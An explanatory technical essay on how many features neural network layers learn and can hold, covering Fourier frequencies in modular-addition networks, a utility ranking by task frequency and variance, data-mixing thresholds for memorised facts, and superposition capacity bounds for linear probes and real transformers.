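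The paper attributes the single frequencies to competition within each neuron. A neuron starts with a random mixture of all frequencies, and each frequency grows faster the larger it already is and the better its input and output angles match. Small early advantages compound until one frequency dominates. The researchers call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates.

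While the weights are small, neurons do not affect one another, so the frequency that becomes dominant in one neuron does not depend on the frequencies of the others. The paper also shows that training at this stage maximises the average margin. This average depends only on the total amplitude, as the sum over wrong answers showed. It would be the same if every neuron had the same frequency, so training at this stage does not favour a variety of frequencies.

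A wide network could use every frequency by chance alone. If each of 512 neurons settled on one of 11 frequencies at random, the probability of any frequency going unused would be below 1 in 10²⁰. The experiment is therefore good evidence that wide networks of this kind use every frequency, but it gives little reason to think they benefit from doing so. The researchers report the same patterns for other moduli if the network is wide enough.

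The researchers' theorems do not prove that networks use every feature. The theorems concern squaring neurons, whereas the main experiments used ReLU because squaring often made training unstable and let a few neurons dominate. To connect the two, the researchers replaced the ReLU function in a trained network with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent when the replacement squared the input or took its absolute value, but fell to about 4 percent, no better than guessing, when it cubed the input or left it unchanged. A ReLU network evidently relies on the part of the function that treats positive and negative inputs alike, as squaring also does.

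### From modular addition to other groups

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, published by the same team in June 2026, extends the analysis to every finite group, with irreducible representations in place of frequencies. These are the smallest building blocks of any description of the group by matrices. In modular addition they are single waves, but a group in which the order of composition matters also has irreducible representations made of larger matrices.

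The June paper proves that, with probability 1, each neuron ends up with one irreducible representation, counting a representation and its mirror image as one. Within that representation, the neuron keeps only the simplest kind of matrix, one of rank one. For groups in which order does not matter, the paper also proves even coverage. The assumptions behind the main results of both papers differ:

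| Result | Starting weights | Width |
|---|---|---|
| February: a fully covered network gives the right answers | None needed; assumes the finished pattern | Same number of neurons for every frequency |
| February: a neuron keeps its single frequency early in training | Very small, one frequency per neuron | Large, with smaller starting weights for wider networks |
| February: the best-aligned frequency wins within a neuron | Very small, all frequencies equally strong | Stated for one neuron |
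| June: one representation per neuron, any finite group | Random lists of fixed length, small output scale | Any |
| June: even coverage, order irrelevant | Random lists of fixed length, small output scale | Number of neurons tends to infinity |

All five results use squaring neurons, and the training results assume that the network sees every possible pair. The June proofs also assume that the output scale stays fixed while the frequencies form, and they replace the usual loss with an approximation that is accurate only while scores are small. The even-coverage theorem excludes groups with a representation that is its own mirror image, so it covers modular addition with any odd modulus, prime or not, but not with an even one.

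Networks cover the features less evenly when order matters. The researchers trained a wide network on the 24 ways of shuffling four items and found that neurons more often learned representations with larger matrices. They attribute this to the random start, which gives a larger representation more initial weight.

For these groups, a network that uses every feature also need not use a number of features proportional to the group's size. The groups formed by shuffles of four, five and six items have 24, 120 and 720 elements, but only 5, 7 and 11 irreducible representations. A network that used all of these representations would go from 5 features to 11 while the group grew thirtyfold. Counting every matrix entry as a feature would restore proportionality, because the squares of the representations' matrix sizes always add up to the number of elements in the group.

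### The cost in neurons and data

A network can cover every frequency only if it has enough neurons, and several are needed for each one. The hand-built solution of Kam and colleagues uses eight. Write x and y for the angles of the two inputs at some frequency. Two squaring neurons produce the product of the cosines:

(cos x + cos y)² − (cos x − cos y)² = 4 cos x cos y

Two more neurons produce 4 sin x sin y in the same way, and subtracting this from the first product leaves 4 cos(x + y). Another four neurons produce 4 sin(x + y). The output layer can use the cosine and sine of x + y to compute the score of every candidate without any unwanted peaks. All 56 frequencies of modulus 113 take 448 neurons.

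Marchetti and colleagues need only six neurons per frequency, and they extend the construction to sums of more than two numbers. For a sequence of k elements from a cyclic group (the general name for addition with a modulus) of size |G|, neurons that raise their input to the power k can represent the task exactly if their number is at least

(k + 1) · 2^(k−1) · ⌊|G|/2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With |G| = 113 and k = 2, this comes to 3 × 2 × 56 = 336 neurons. With k = 3 it is 4 × 4 × 56 = 896, and with k = 10 it is more than 315,000. The power of two appears because the network has to isolate the product of all k inputs by adding and subtracting powers of their sums with different combinations of signs.

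The number of frequencies is 56 in every case. A longer sequence makes the task larger and requires more neurons, but adds no features. The extra neurons are necessary only in a two-layer network. A recurrent network, which reads one element at a time and carries the running total forward, could reuse the same 336 neurons for a sequence of any length. Marchetti and colleagues prove that weights that do this exist and have some experimental evidence that training finds them.

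The formula gives a sufficient width. In 2,205 training runs across 21 group sizes, 21 widths and 5 sequence lengths, Marchetti and colleagues found that the width needed for near-perfect learning followed the formula's pattern, though some narrower networks still performed well with partial solutions.

Networks trained from random starts need more neurons than hand-built ones to cover every frequency. If neurons settle on frequencies at random, covering all 56 takes about 258 neurons on average, and even then many frequencies would have only one neuron, too few to cancel the unwanted terms. The number of neurons needed for coverage grows slightly faster than the modulus. A network whose width grew only in proportion to the modulus would therefore gradually start to miss frequencies, unless it began with spare neurons.

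A shortage of data is less likely to be the obstacle. Kam and colleagues cite a theorem from Tian (2025), *Provable scaling laws of feature emergence from learning dynamics of grokking*, that on the order of M log M examples suffice for a group of M elements. For M = 113, M ln M is about 534, while the task has 12,769 possible pairs. The theorem doesn't specify the constant factor, so the number of examples needed may differ from 534, but the number of pairs grows as the square of M and exceeds any fixed multiple of M log M once M is large enough.

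### Whether a network needs the wider margin

A network can answer correctly with just one frequency, so it does not need the wider margin, and larger amplitudes can make up for a narrow one. At modulus 47, Kam and colleagues bring the cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of classification error, below 10⁻¹² with only the four lowest frequencies. This requires an amplitude of more than 100 at each frequency, compared with about 1.3 when all 23 are used.

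Defenders of full coverage reply that real networks cannot raise their amplitudes without a tradeoff. The February paper tests this with hand-built networks for modulus 23, each with 128 neurons of equal strength. The loss, averaged over every possible choice of frequencies, was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four, 3 × 10⁻⁸ with eight and about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11. The researchers conclude that full coverage makes the most efficient use of a fixed set of neurons.

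For neurons of equal strength, that is right. But four frequencies already give the right answer a probability of about 97 percent, and eight leave almost no error. The last three frequencies lower the loss by an amount that would hardly matter in practice, and ordinary weight decay could easily outweigh it. A better argument for the view comes from how training starts. If enough neurons settle on frequencies independently, they cover the whole set, whether or not the last few frequencies improve the answers.

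## The view that network width and occurrence rates set the number

A third view is that a layer's width fixes how many features it keeps, and occurrence rates largely determine which ones. A network trained only on modular addition can use all its neurons for that task, but a language model has to divide its neurons among many tasks, some thousands of times more common than others. On this view, that division affects the feature count more than the size of any single task does. In this section, "task size" means the number of tasks or facts in the training mix.

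### Skills learned in order of use

An early version of the idea comes from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They wanted to explain why a language model's average error falls smoothly as the model grows, while individual abilities often appear suddenly. They assumed that knowledge comes in separate pieces, which they called quanta, and that a network either learns a piece or doesn't. It learns the most useful pieces first, and the probability that a prediction needs the kth piece is proportional to

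1/k^(α+1)

A network that has learned the first n quanta still makes errors on the rest, whose probabilities add up to roughly a constant times 1/n^α. Each new quantum removes one kind of error abruptly, but the error averaged over thousands of quanta falls smoothly. Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083 for the Pythia family of language models. At that α, a network must learn about 4,200 times as many quanta to halve the error that learning can remove.

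If each quantum takes up C parameters, a network with P parameters can learn about P/C of them. This number depends only on the network, so adding a thousand rarer quanta to the end of the list doesn't change it. Training data can be the tighter limit, because a network needs some minimum number of examples of each quantum. When data is the limit, ten times as much data lets the network learn about eight times as many quanta at the same α. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) combines the two limits and points out that further passes over the same text add no new rare skills.

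Michaud and colleagues tested the model on 500 artificial subtasks whose occurrence rates followed a power law. In each subtask, a network had to determine whether the number of 1s among three particular bits, out of 100, was odd or even. They trained networks with 10 to 500 neurons, and the wider ones solved more subtasks, roughly in order from most to least frequent.

Michaud and colleagues' evidence from real language is much weaker. They grouped 10,000 correct predictions of the smallest Pythia model by the weight changes that training on each one would cause, and treated each group as a quantum. Group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, while the theory predicted 1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so quite different exponents would also have matched the theory. On most words, performance improved at several model sizes instead of one, so most predictions would have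 to depend on several quanta at once. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything comes in discrete pieces.

The order of learning is also open to dispute. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the effect of parameters well but usually underestimates how fast error falls with training steps. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reviews rival accounts, in which a skill is learned only after its prerequisites or after a more common skill has been learned. A quantum is a skill, which might use one feature or hundreds, so even a perfect count of quanta would not give the number of features.

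### The utility ranking

*Why Larger Models Learn More*, from May 2026, applies the same reasoning to directions in a layer, so its claim is about features. Its theory concerns a mixture of regression tasks, whose answers are quantities instead of categories. Each input is a list of independent random numbers. The correct answer to a task consists of the input's coordinates along certain directions, each multiplied by a fixed factor. Each of these directions is a feature. A feature with a larger factor explains more of the variance in the task's answers. Different tasks use perpendicular directions.

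A shared encoder compresses the input into N numbers, where N is the network's width. A separate decoder for each task then estimates the answer from those numbers. The encoder and decoders are linear, so they can only multiply by fixed weights and add.

If the encoder keeps a direction, the decoder can reproduce that part of the answer exactly. If the encoder drops it, the other directions contain no information about it, and the squared error rises by the variance that the feature explains. This costs the network something only when the task comes up. On average, then, dropping a feature costs its utility:

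utility = occurrence rate of the task × variance the feature explains

Keeping the N features with the highest utility gives the lowest possible loss. Ky Fan's maximum principle, a standard result on matrices, shows that an encoder cannot do better by keeping blends of several directions. The mathematics is the same as in principal component analysis, a common method for summarising data with a few directions.

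According to this theorem, the layer ends up with exactly N features if the mix offers at least that many. Adding another task would then replace the weakest features of the other tasks with the new task's strongest ones, without raising the total. If the mix offers fewer than N, the network learns them all. The count therefore rises in proportion to the number of tasks until it reaches the width, then stays flat.

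### One common task and one rare task

Suppose a mix has two tasks, and the features of each explain variance 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. A network trained on either task alone would learn that task's main feature at width 1. The table shows which feature each additional neuron adds when both tasks share the network, with the feature's utility in brackets.

| Width | Rates 0.95 and 0.05 | Rates 0.99 and 0.01 |
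|---|---|---|
| 1 | common 1 (0.950) | common 1 (0.990) |
| 2 | common 2 (0.238) | common 2 (0.248) |
| 3 | common 3 (0.106) | common 3 (0.110) |
| 4 | common 4 (0.059) | common 4 (0.062) |
| 5 | **rare 1 (0.050)** | common 5 (0.040) |
| 6 | common 5 (0.038) | common 6 (0.028) |
| 7 | common 6 (0.026) | common 7 (0.020) |
| 8 | common 7 (0.019) | common 8 (0.015) |
| 9 | common 8 (0.015) | common 9 (0.012) |
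| 10 | rare 2 (0.013) | **rare 1 (0.010)** |

When the tasks occur at rates of 0.95 and 0.05, the network has no features for the rare task until width 5. The first one then removes 61 percent of that task's error in one step. At rates of 0.99 and 0.01, the first feature for the rare task doesn't appear until width 10, which is the rare feature's critical width.

The critical width depends on how many common features rank above the first rare one. Common feature j has utility π_c/j² and the first rare feature has utility π_r, where π_c and π_r are the rates of the common and rare tasks. The common feature therefore ranks higher if j is less than √(π_c/π_r), and the critical width is this square root, rounded up. For the two mixes, the square roots are √19 ≈ 4.4 and √99 ≈ 9.95, so the critical widths are 5 and 10. Making the rare task a hundred times rarer raises the critical width only about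 tenfold.

The square root comes from the 1/j² pattern. If the variances fall as 1/j^s, the critical width is roughly

(π_c/π_r)^(1/s)

| Ratio of rates | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19 | 5 | 3 |
| 99 | 99 | 10 | 5 |
| 999 | 999 | 32 | 10 |

A small s means that the common task is complex, with many features that matter almost equally. Such a task can fill a layer for a long time before a rare task gets any room. A rare task can make up for its rarity if its features explain more variance, since doubling the variance raises utility as much as doubling the rate.

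Far above the critical width, the rare task gets a larger share of the features than of the data. With the 1/j² pattern, each task's number of features becomes proportional to the square root of its occurrence rate, so a task with 5 percent of the data gets about 19 percent of the features, and one with 1 percent gets about 9 percent.

### How training loses a rare feature

The ranking describes the best possible solution, which training might not reach. *Why Larger Models Learn More* therefore also examines what happens if one of the encoder's directions turns slightly from a common feature towards the rare one. For a turn through an angle θ, the loss changes by

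(utility of common feature − utility of rare feature) × sin²θ

In the first mix at width 4, the weakest common feature has utility 0.059 and the rare one 0.050, so any turn towards the rare feature raises the loss. At width 5, the weakest common feature would have utility 0.038, and even a tiny turn towards the rare feature lowers the loss. Gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss, can therefore find the rare feature at width 5 but cannot keep it at width 4.

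But learning a rare feature may still be slow, because rare examples come far apart. An update on a rare example turns the encoder towards the rare feature, and updates on the common examples that follow turn it back. In the simplest case, with one neuron and two features, G common updates shrink the neuron's alignment with the rare feature by a factor of about e^(−2ηG), where η is the step size. With a step size of 0.001 and a gap of 1,280 steps, only 8 percent of the alignment is left when the next rare example arrives.

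A wider layer weakens this pull. The paper proves that the size of the common tasks' combined update cannot exceed 2√(uδ), where u is their highest utility and δ is the total utility of the common features the layer still lacks. In the two-task example, δ falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, so making the layer ten times wider lowers this limit by a factor of about three.

### Tests on 32 artificial tasks

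The researchers trained networks of different widths on 32 tasks. Within each task, the variance of the jth feature fell as 1/j², so five features covered 90 percent of the task. In one set of runs, the occurrence rate of the kth most common task was proportional to 1/k. Under the utility ranking, the rarest task should then get its first feature at a width of about 45. The trained networks closely followed the predicted boundary across all the tasks, and their total loss also matched the prediction. Training ten times longer, for a million steps, did not help narrow networks learn the tasks they had missed.

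For the mixture of 32 single-feature tasks, the ranking predicts that the kth most common task needs a width of exactly k. The results matched this prediction to within the spacing of the 17 widths tested.

When the tasks differed in complexity, occurrence rate alone no longer predicted the order in which the networks learned features. In one run, the most common task needed two features to cover 90 percent of its variance and the rarest needed twelve. The third feature of the rarest task had a higher utility than some later features of more common tasks, and the networks learned it sooner. Utility still predicted the loss, which a simple ranking by rate would not have done.

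To test retention, the researchers withheld the rarest task for between 64 and 1,280 steps at a time and then presented it in one concentrated batch, keeping its overall rate the same. At a rate of about 0.06 percent and the longest gap, rare examples filled about 400 of the batch's 512 places. Longer gaps left networks of every width with less of the rare task's signal, but narrow networks lost far more, picking up some signal after each batch and losing nearly all of it before the next.

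The networks in this test had widths from 32 to 256. If the variances again fell as 1/j², the ranking implies a critical width of about 114 for the rarest task, so networks of width 32 and 96 should have lost that task regardless of spacing. The effect of the gaps is therefore easiest to interpret in the wider networks. This effect also shows that the utility ranking is incomplete, because it includes the occurrence rate but not the spacing, and a network could learn one of two tasks with equal utility differently if that task came in bursts.

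These networks satisfied the theorem's main assumptions by design. The experiments show that ordinary training finds the solution the theorem describes, but they can't show that language is made of tasks like these. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025), which helped inspire this set-up, had already analysed a nonlinear version. It proved that when the strengths of the features follow a power law, a two-layer network learns each feature abruptly while its total loss falls smoothly.

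### Injected tasks in language models

The researchers then trained five versions of OLMo, an open language model, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters and main layers 64 to 4,096 wide. They injected two tasks into the ordinary training text, which was unlikely to contain them already. They picked 100 tokens at random and assigned them the numbers 0 to 99. In one task, a third token indicated whether the first number was smaller than the second, and in the other it gave their sum modulo 100. The lowest injection rate was one example in every ten batches of text.

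Larger models learned the tasks at lower occurrence rates. On modular addition, only the larger models at higher occurrence rates made the delayed jump to correct answers on unseen pairs. The comparison task gives some evidence that larger models don't simply learn everything faster. When that task was fairly common, models of all sizes had about the same loss on it once they were equally good at predicting ordinary text. At one example per batch, the smaller models levelled off one after another while the larger ones kept improving.

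Spacing also affected the comparison task. Models did worse with 100 examples every 100 batches than with one example per batch. In the neurons most involved in the task, the 20-million-parameter model's updates from ordinary text often happened to overlap in direction with its updates from the task. Their average similarity was 0.10, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with almost zero in the 1-billion-parameter model.

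The comparison task needs only one feature, the order of the 100 tokens. The researchers found a direction for it in the first layer, and when they swapped the values along this direction between examples, the answer changed as expected 96 percent of the time. For modular addition they counted Fourier frequencies, which is the closest the study comes to measuring how many features a language model uses for a task. The number of frequencies rose with model size when the occurrence rate was fixed, and with occurrence rate in the 1-billion-parameter model.

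The method of counting makes that rise hard to interpret. The researchers counted a frequency as present in a layer if it explained more than about 4 percent of the variation between sums, twice what each of the 50 possible frequencies would explain if all contributed equally. At most 24 frequencies can pass this test in one layer. A network that used all 50 equally would score zero, so the test cannot detect the full, even coverage that defenders of proportional growth predict. The researchers also added up the counts from all layers, so one frequency that appears in ten layers counts ten times. A higher total could mean that the network uses more frequencies or that the same few appear in more layers.

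Models with more detected frequencies also tended to answer correctly, so part of the rise may reflect the difference between models that had learned the task and models that had not. The modulus was 100 in every run, so the experiment can't show whether a larger modulus would need more frequencies. It supports the claim that model size and occurrence rate affect how well a model represents a task, but it doesn't test whether the layer has a cut-off at N features.

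### Facts and web text

Memorised facts provide a better numerical test. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on web text mixed with invented biographies. Each biography had five facts, such as a birth date and an employer. For a given share of biographies in the data, models below a critical size memorised almost none of them, while models somewhat above it memorised most. Longer training barely helped. When biographies made up 20 percent of the data, a 70-million-parameter model still had near-zero accuracy after training on each one about 3,000 times.

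Gu and colleagues explain this with a model that allocates its limited capacity wherever it reduces the error most. Suppose the error on web text falls as 1/M^α with model size M. One more unit of capacity then reduces it by an amount proportional to 1/M^(α+1). Learning a fact is worthwhile only if the fact occurs often enough that learning it reduces the error by more than this per unit of capacity. This is the same argument as the utility ranking, with parameters in place of neurons. In the two-task example, the value of the next common feature falls as 1/N², so the lowest occurrence rate at which the network still learns a rare task also falls as 1/N².

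The researchers estimated α at 0.283 from the error on web text, which predicts that the threshold rate falls with an exponent of 1.283 as models grow. They then trained models on 10,000 biographies with widely varying occurrence rates and measured an exponent of 1.152, so doubling a model's size let it learn facts about 2.2 times rarer. This result supports the view more strongly than the OLMo runs do, because the prediction came from a separate measurement and could easily have been wrong.

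In the same study, the researchers also varied the number of facts. A 410-million-parameter model failed to learn the full set of 1.28 million biographies, and they then trained it again on random subsets.

| Biographies in training | Accuracy over all 1.28 million |
|---|---|
| 320,000 | 23.5% |
| 640,000 | 37.5% |
| 720,000 | 39.8% |
| 800,000 | near 0 |
| 1,280,000 | near 0 |

The model learned more facts as the number of biographies grew to 720,000, but at 800,000 it learned almost none. Each additional biography makes all the others rarer, and because all the biographies were equally common, they fell below the threshold together somewhere between these sizes. None of the simple growth curves has such a sudden collapse. Where rates vary, as in ordinary text, a model would presumably lose the rarest facts first. Memorised facts are also only a stand-in for features, since nobody looked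 inside these models to see how they stored the facts.

### Tasks that share features

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, every task has its own directions, so an additional task can only take width away from the others. Real tasks overlap, though, and learning one can help with another. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) measured the smallest transformer that could learn various kinds of arithmetic. Modular addition is hard for small models, but training it together with easier tasks, such as finding the largest of several numbers, reduced the number of parameters needed by a factor of two to seven. The models trained on both kinds of task arranged the numbers by size or by whether they were odd or even, while the models trained on addition alone mostly did not.

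The benefit depended on which tasks were paired. Training on addition together with a task that alternately adds and subtracts gave no benefit. When the researchers scrambled the addition table, so that the answers were unrelated to the numbers' order, including the easier tasks roughly doubled the parameters needed.

The utility ranking can account for some of this. If two tasks use the same direction, its utility is the sum of its value to each, so the network can keep a feature for a rare task if a common task also needs it. But this does not explain why a small model learns addition more easily alongside other tasks than by itself. When addition is the only task, nothing else competes for the model's neurons, so it should do at least as well. The easier tasks must be helping training find a more efficient solution, which the theorem cannot explain because it describes only the best solution.

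Few studies directly count features as more tasks are added to a mix. *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (2025) comes fairly close. It trained a learner on 50 tasks, one after another, and the learner updated a shared representation along the way. On artificial tasks, the number of updates closely matched the number of dimensions the tasks shared. On 50 digit-recognition tasks, it grew more slowly than the number of tasks. If each update adds roughly one feature, the number of features depends on how much new structure the tasks add, and fifty similar tasks may need only a few features.

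Other studies vary the number of tasks but measure something other than the number of features. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) trained networks on two or three kinds of modular arithmetic at once and found that the solutions shared four to eight directions in the space of weights, not activations. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) found that networks trained on two or three tasks had more similar representations than networks trained on one, even if they had no task in common. This is consistent with shared features but doesn't show how many there are. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), tiny networks computed one to six logic gates, and the number of explanations that fitted their behaviour fell as the number of gates rose to four.

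### The linear encoder

The exact cut-off at N features also depends on how simple the network is. Only the decoder receives the task's label, so the encoder has to compress each input without information about which task it belongs to. In a language model, the context usually makes the task clear early, so later layers could use the same neurons for chess in one text and for French in another. A network that received the label before compressing the input could handle all 32 single-feature tasks with one neuron.

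The theorem also assumes unlimited data. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) analyses nonlinear networks that learn from a limited number of examples, again with features whose strengths follow a power law. More features become learnable as the number of examples grows, until every feature in the target is learnable. With too little data, a wide network would therefore learn fewer features than its width allows.

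The most important restriction is the absence of superposition. In the artificial tasks, unlike in language, every feature is active on every input, so there is no benefit to representing more than N features in the layer. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* treats a network that represents only the most common features, without interference, as the special case of weak superposition. With strong superposition, a layer much narrower than the critical width for rare features could still represent them, though with some interference, and N would no longer limit how many features it holds.

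## How many features fit in a layer of given width

The geometric view depends on a layer being able to store and read back exponentially many features when few are active at once. But networks also have to compute new features from the stored ones, and the known limit on how many they can compute is much lower, roughly the square of the width. Both limits depend on the number of features m, the width d and the number of active features k.

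### The toy models of 2022

The experiments that made the idea popular used artificial data. Elhage and colleagues generated lists of m numbers, each representing the strength of one feature. Each number was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A small network compressed each list into d numbers, with d smaller than m, and then had to reconstruct the list from them. The network stored each feature along its own direction, read it back along the same direction, added an adjustable constant to each reading and applied a ReLU. Errors on some features counted more heavily than errors on others.

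Without that last step, the network always kept the d most important features and dropped the rest. With it, the network still kept only d features when every feature was active in every input. When features were active less often, it began to store them in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions. The less important features shared dimensions first, and when activity was rare enough, all the features did. The pattern was much the same for 20 features in 5 dimensions and for 80 features in 20 dimensions.

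*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* shows why rarity matters by working through the smallest case, with two features and only one dimension to store them. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, always at strength 1. A network that stores the first feature and always outputs zero for the second has an average squared error of p. If the network instead stores the first as +1 and the second as −1, it makes errors only when both are present, because they cancel and it misses both. Its average error is then 2p². With p at 1 percent, sharing the dimension cuts the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. Sharing stops reducing the error once p reaches one half, or one third if the first network outputs the second feature's average value instead of zero.

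Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this would apply to real networks. Their experiments also did not show how many features a wide layer could hold.

### Storing features and reading them back

Garg and colleagues answer that question by separating two claims that researchers had often treated as one, even though the first can hold without the second. The first, linear representation, is that a layer's activations are a sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. The second, linear accessibility, is that a fixed weighted sum of the activations, called a linear probe, recovers each feature's strength.

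If any method of decoding is allowed, the number of dimensions needed is of order

k log(m/k)

This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to reconstruct a signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. The decoder picks the list of feature strengths with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that could have produced the activations. If the feature directions are suitable, it recovers every combination of up to k features exactly.

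Linear probes need more room. Garg and colleagues prove that order k² log m dimensions are enough to read every feature within a fixed error, whichever k features are active. They also prove that no arrangement can do with fewer than order

(k²/log k) log(m/k)

so the first figure is close to the best possible. In both cases the number of features appears only inside a logarithm, which is why the number that fit grows exponentially with width.

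The table gives the required dimensions, using natural logarithms and ignoring constant factors.

| Features stored (m) | Active at once (k) | Any decoder | Linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20 | 216 | 5,526 |
| 10 million | 20 | 262 | 6,447 |
| 1 million | 40 | 405 | 22,105 |

Adding nine million features raises the required width by about a fifth. Doubling the number of active features nearly doubles the required width for the best decoder and quadruples it for linear probes.

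How much of a layer a larger task takes up therefore depends mostly on whether the task makes more features active at once. Learning about a million obscure villages would add many features, but hardly any text mentions more than a few of those villages. Following a story with forty characters instead of twenty might add few new features but double the number that must be active together, so it could take up far more of the layer than the villages would.

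Modular addition is an extreme case because every frequency the network uses is active for every pair of numbers. The number of features active at once, k, therefore equals the total number of features, m. Overlapping the features' directions doesn't reduce the width the layer needs, as it would for rarely active features, where the number that fit can grow exponentially with width.

### Why linear probes need k² dimensions

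The proof that order k² log m dimensions are enough uses random directions. Give each feature a list of d entries, each of them +1/√d or −1/√d depending on a coin toss. The overlap between two such directions is the average of d random signs, so it is usually near zero. By Hoeffding's inequality, it exceeds a limit μ with probability at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are about m²/2 pairs, so some set of directions keeps every overlap below μ if

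d > 4 ln m / μ²

For overlaps below 0.1, this guarantees about 28,000 directions at width 4,096 and about 780 million at width 8,192, since doubling the width squares the guaranteed number.

When k features are active, their errors add up, and in the worst case all have the same sign. To keep their total below a tolerance ε, each overlap must be below ε/k, and substituting ε/k for μ puts k² into the formula.

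Proving that no arrangement can do much better is harder, because a network can store a feature along one direction and read it along another. Suppose it stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.8, 0.6), which overlap heavily. A probe for "cat" along (1, −4/3) still gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". So it is not enough to show that some stored directions must overlap.

Garg and colleagues instead consider a table with a row for each probe and a column for each feature, where each entry is that probe's response to that feature. Accurate reading requires entries near 1 on the diagonal. Because all the information passes through d dimensions, the table's rank (the number of independent rows) is at most d. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that a table with such a diagonal and tiny entries everywhere else must have a high rank. So if d is too small, every sufficiently large group of features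 contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.

To show that many of these pairs involve the same probe, we can link every two features that interfere. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, implies that there are many links overall if every large group of features contains one. Some probe must then respond too strongly to at least 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, and activating those k features together pushes the probe's error above ε.

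Garg and colleagues extend the lower bound to features that are either present or absent, and to probes that add a constant and pass the result through a ReLU. A neuron in the next layer is a probe of this kind, so the k² requirement applies to it too. Reaching the lower k log(m/k) figure for every possible combination of features would take a more elaborate decoder, perhaps spread over several layers.

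The constants omitted from the table are large. With an error tolerance of one half, the random construction needs 16k² ln m dimensions, or about 88,000 for 20 active features out of a million. At width 4,096, it guarantees accurate readings only when at most four of the million features are active at once. This construction therefore cannot show that a real language model has room for a million features with 20 active, though other constructions may do better.

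### Typical combinations of features

Much of that cost comes from requiring every combination of active features to work. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks for less. The active features are fixed first, the directions are then random, and the readings only have to be accurate with high probability. If the activations contain no other noise, the sufficient width is

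d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For 20 active features out of a million, with ε at one half and δ at 1 percent, this comes to about 3,060 dimensions instead of 88,000. Ten million features would need about 3,430, and 40 active features out of a million about 6,120.

The required width now grows with k instead of k² because errors with random signs partly cancel. Twenty errors of equal size and the same sign add up to 20 times one error, but with random signs their total is typically about √20, or 4.5, times one error. The width has to grow with the square of the total error, which gives k² when the signs are the same and k when they are random.

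This is probably closer to what a language model needs, since misreading strange combinations does little harm if they almost never occur. But the guarantee depends on the directions being independent of which features are active, and training could easily break that independence. Vompa mentions "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and may have similar directions. Each then strengthens the reading of the other, which helps in most texts but could make the model misread "Christmas in July".

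Vompa tested the formula with 40,000 simulated trials per setting, using up to 4,096 features in up to 512 dimensions. The simulated failure rates were close to the predicted ones where failures were rare. The simulations used random directions and randomly chosen active features, as the theory assumes, so they confirm the calculation but don't show that trained networks meet its assumptions. Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative.

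### Estimates for real transformers

*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) estimates how many features fit in actual models. The estimate depends on how much overlap a model tolerates, which Guha calculates from the model's token vectors, the lists of numbers that represent the entries in its vocabulary. The tolerance is the average overlap between pairs of these vectors plus two standard deviations. For Llama 2 7B, an open language model with a width of 4,096, it is 0.0645.

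A formula fitted to random vectors gives only about 277 directions at that tolerance, although the model has 32,000 token vectors. Guha concluded that training packs directions much more efficiently than random placement does, and imitated this by using an optimiser to spread up to 32,000 vectors as far apart as possible at various widths. The new formula Guha fitted to the results gives about 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B.

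That figure is weak, partly because the comparison with the vocabulary is unfair. The formula requires every pair of directions to stay within the tolerance, and the token vectors don't meet that requirement. If their overlaps followed a bell curve, about 2 percent of pairs, or more than ten million for 32,000 tokens, would exceed a threshold set two standard deviations above the average. The existence of 32,000 token vectors therefore doesn't show that training beats random packing.

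The extrapolation is also long, from 32,000 optimised vectors to 40 million. Guha fitted two versions of the new formula, one with a single adjustable constant and one with four. Both match the optimised vectors well, with average errors of about 8 and 5 percent in the predicted overlap. But for Llama 2 7B, the version with one constant gives about 2.2 billion directions, more than fifty times as many as the version with four.

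Small changes in the tolerance have an even larger effect. At width 8,192, raising it from 0.05 to 0.09 increases the estimate from 240 million to 200 trillion. Guha therefore warns that the absolute numbers are unreliable and recommends using them only to compare models. The method can't compare all models, though. It fails for those whose token vectors overlap too much, and most of these models have smaller widths.

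The estimate also does not account for how many features are active at once. With overlaps of 0.0645, eight active features whose errors have the same sign can make an absent feature appear more than half present, so forty million directions would not guarantee forty million usable features. Guha makes the related point that having room for a direction does not show that the model has learned a feature to put there.

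### Computing with features

Even if a layer stored a billion features, the next layer could not necessarily use them all. Garg and colleagues note that a next layer with d neurons applies only d probes. To use more than d features, that layer has to compute with combinations of them, and its weights must specify which computations to perform.

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) prove a limit on how many features fit in a layer of given width for simple logical tasks. In the main task, each input feature is either present or absent, and the network must compute m new features, each present only if two particular inputs are. "Happy dog", for example, requires both "happy" and "dog". Another task is to rearrange the input features in a prescribed order. They show that a network able to handle every version of such a task needs at least order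 m log m parameters and order √(m log m) neurons.

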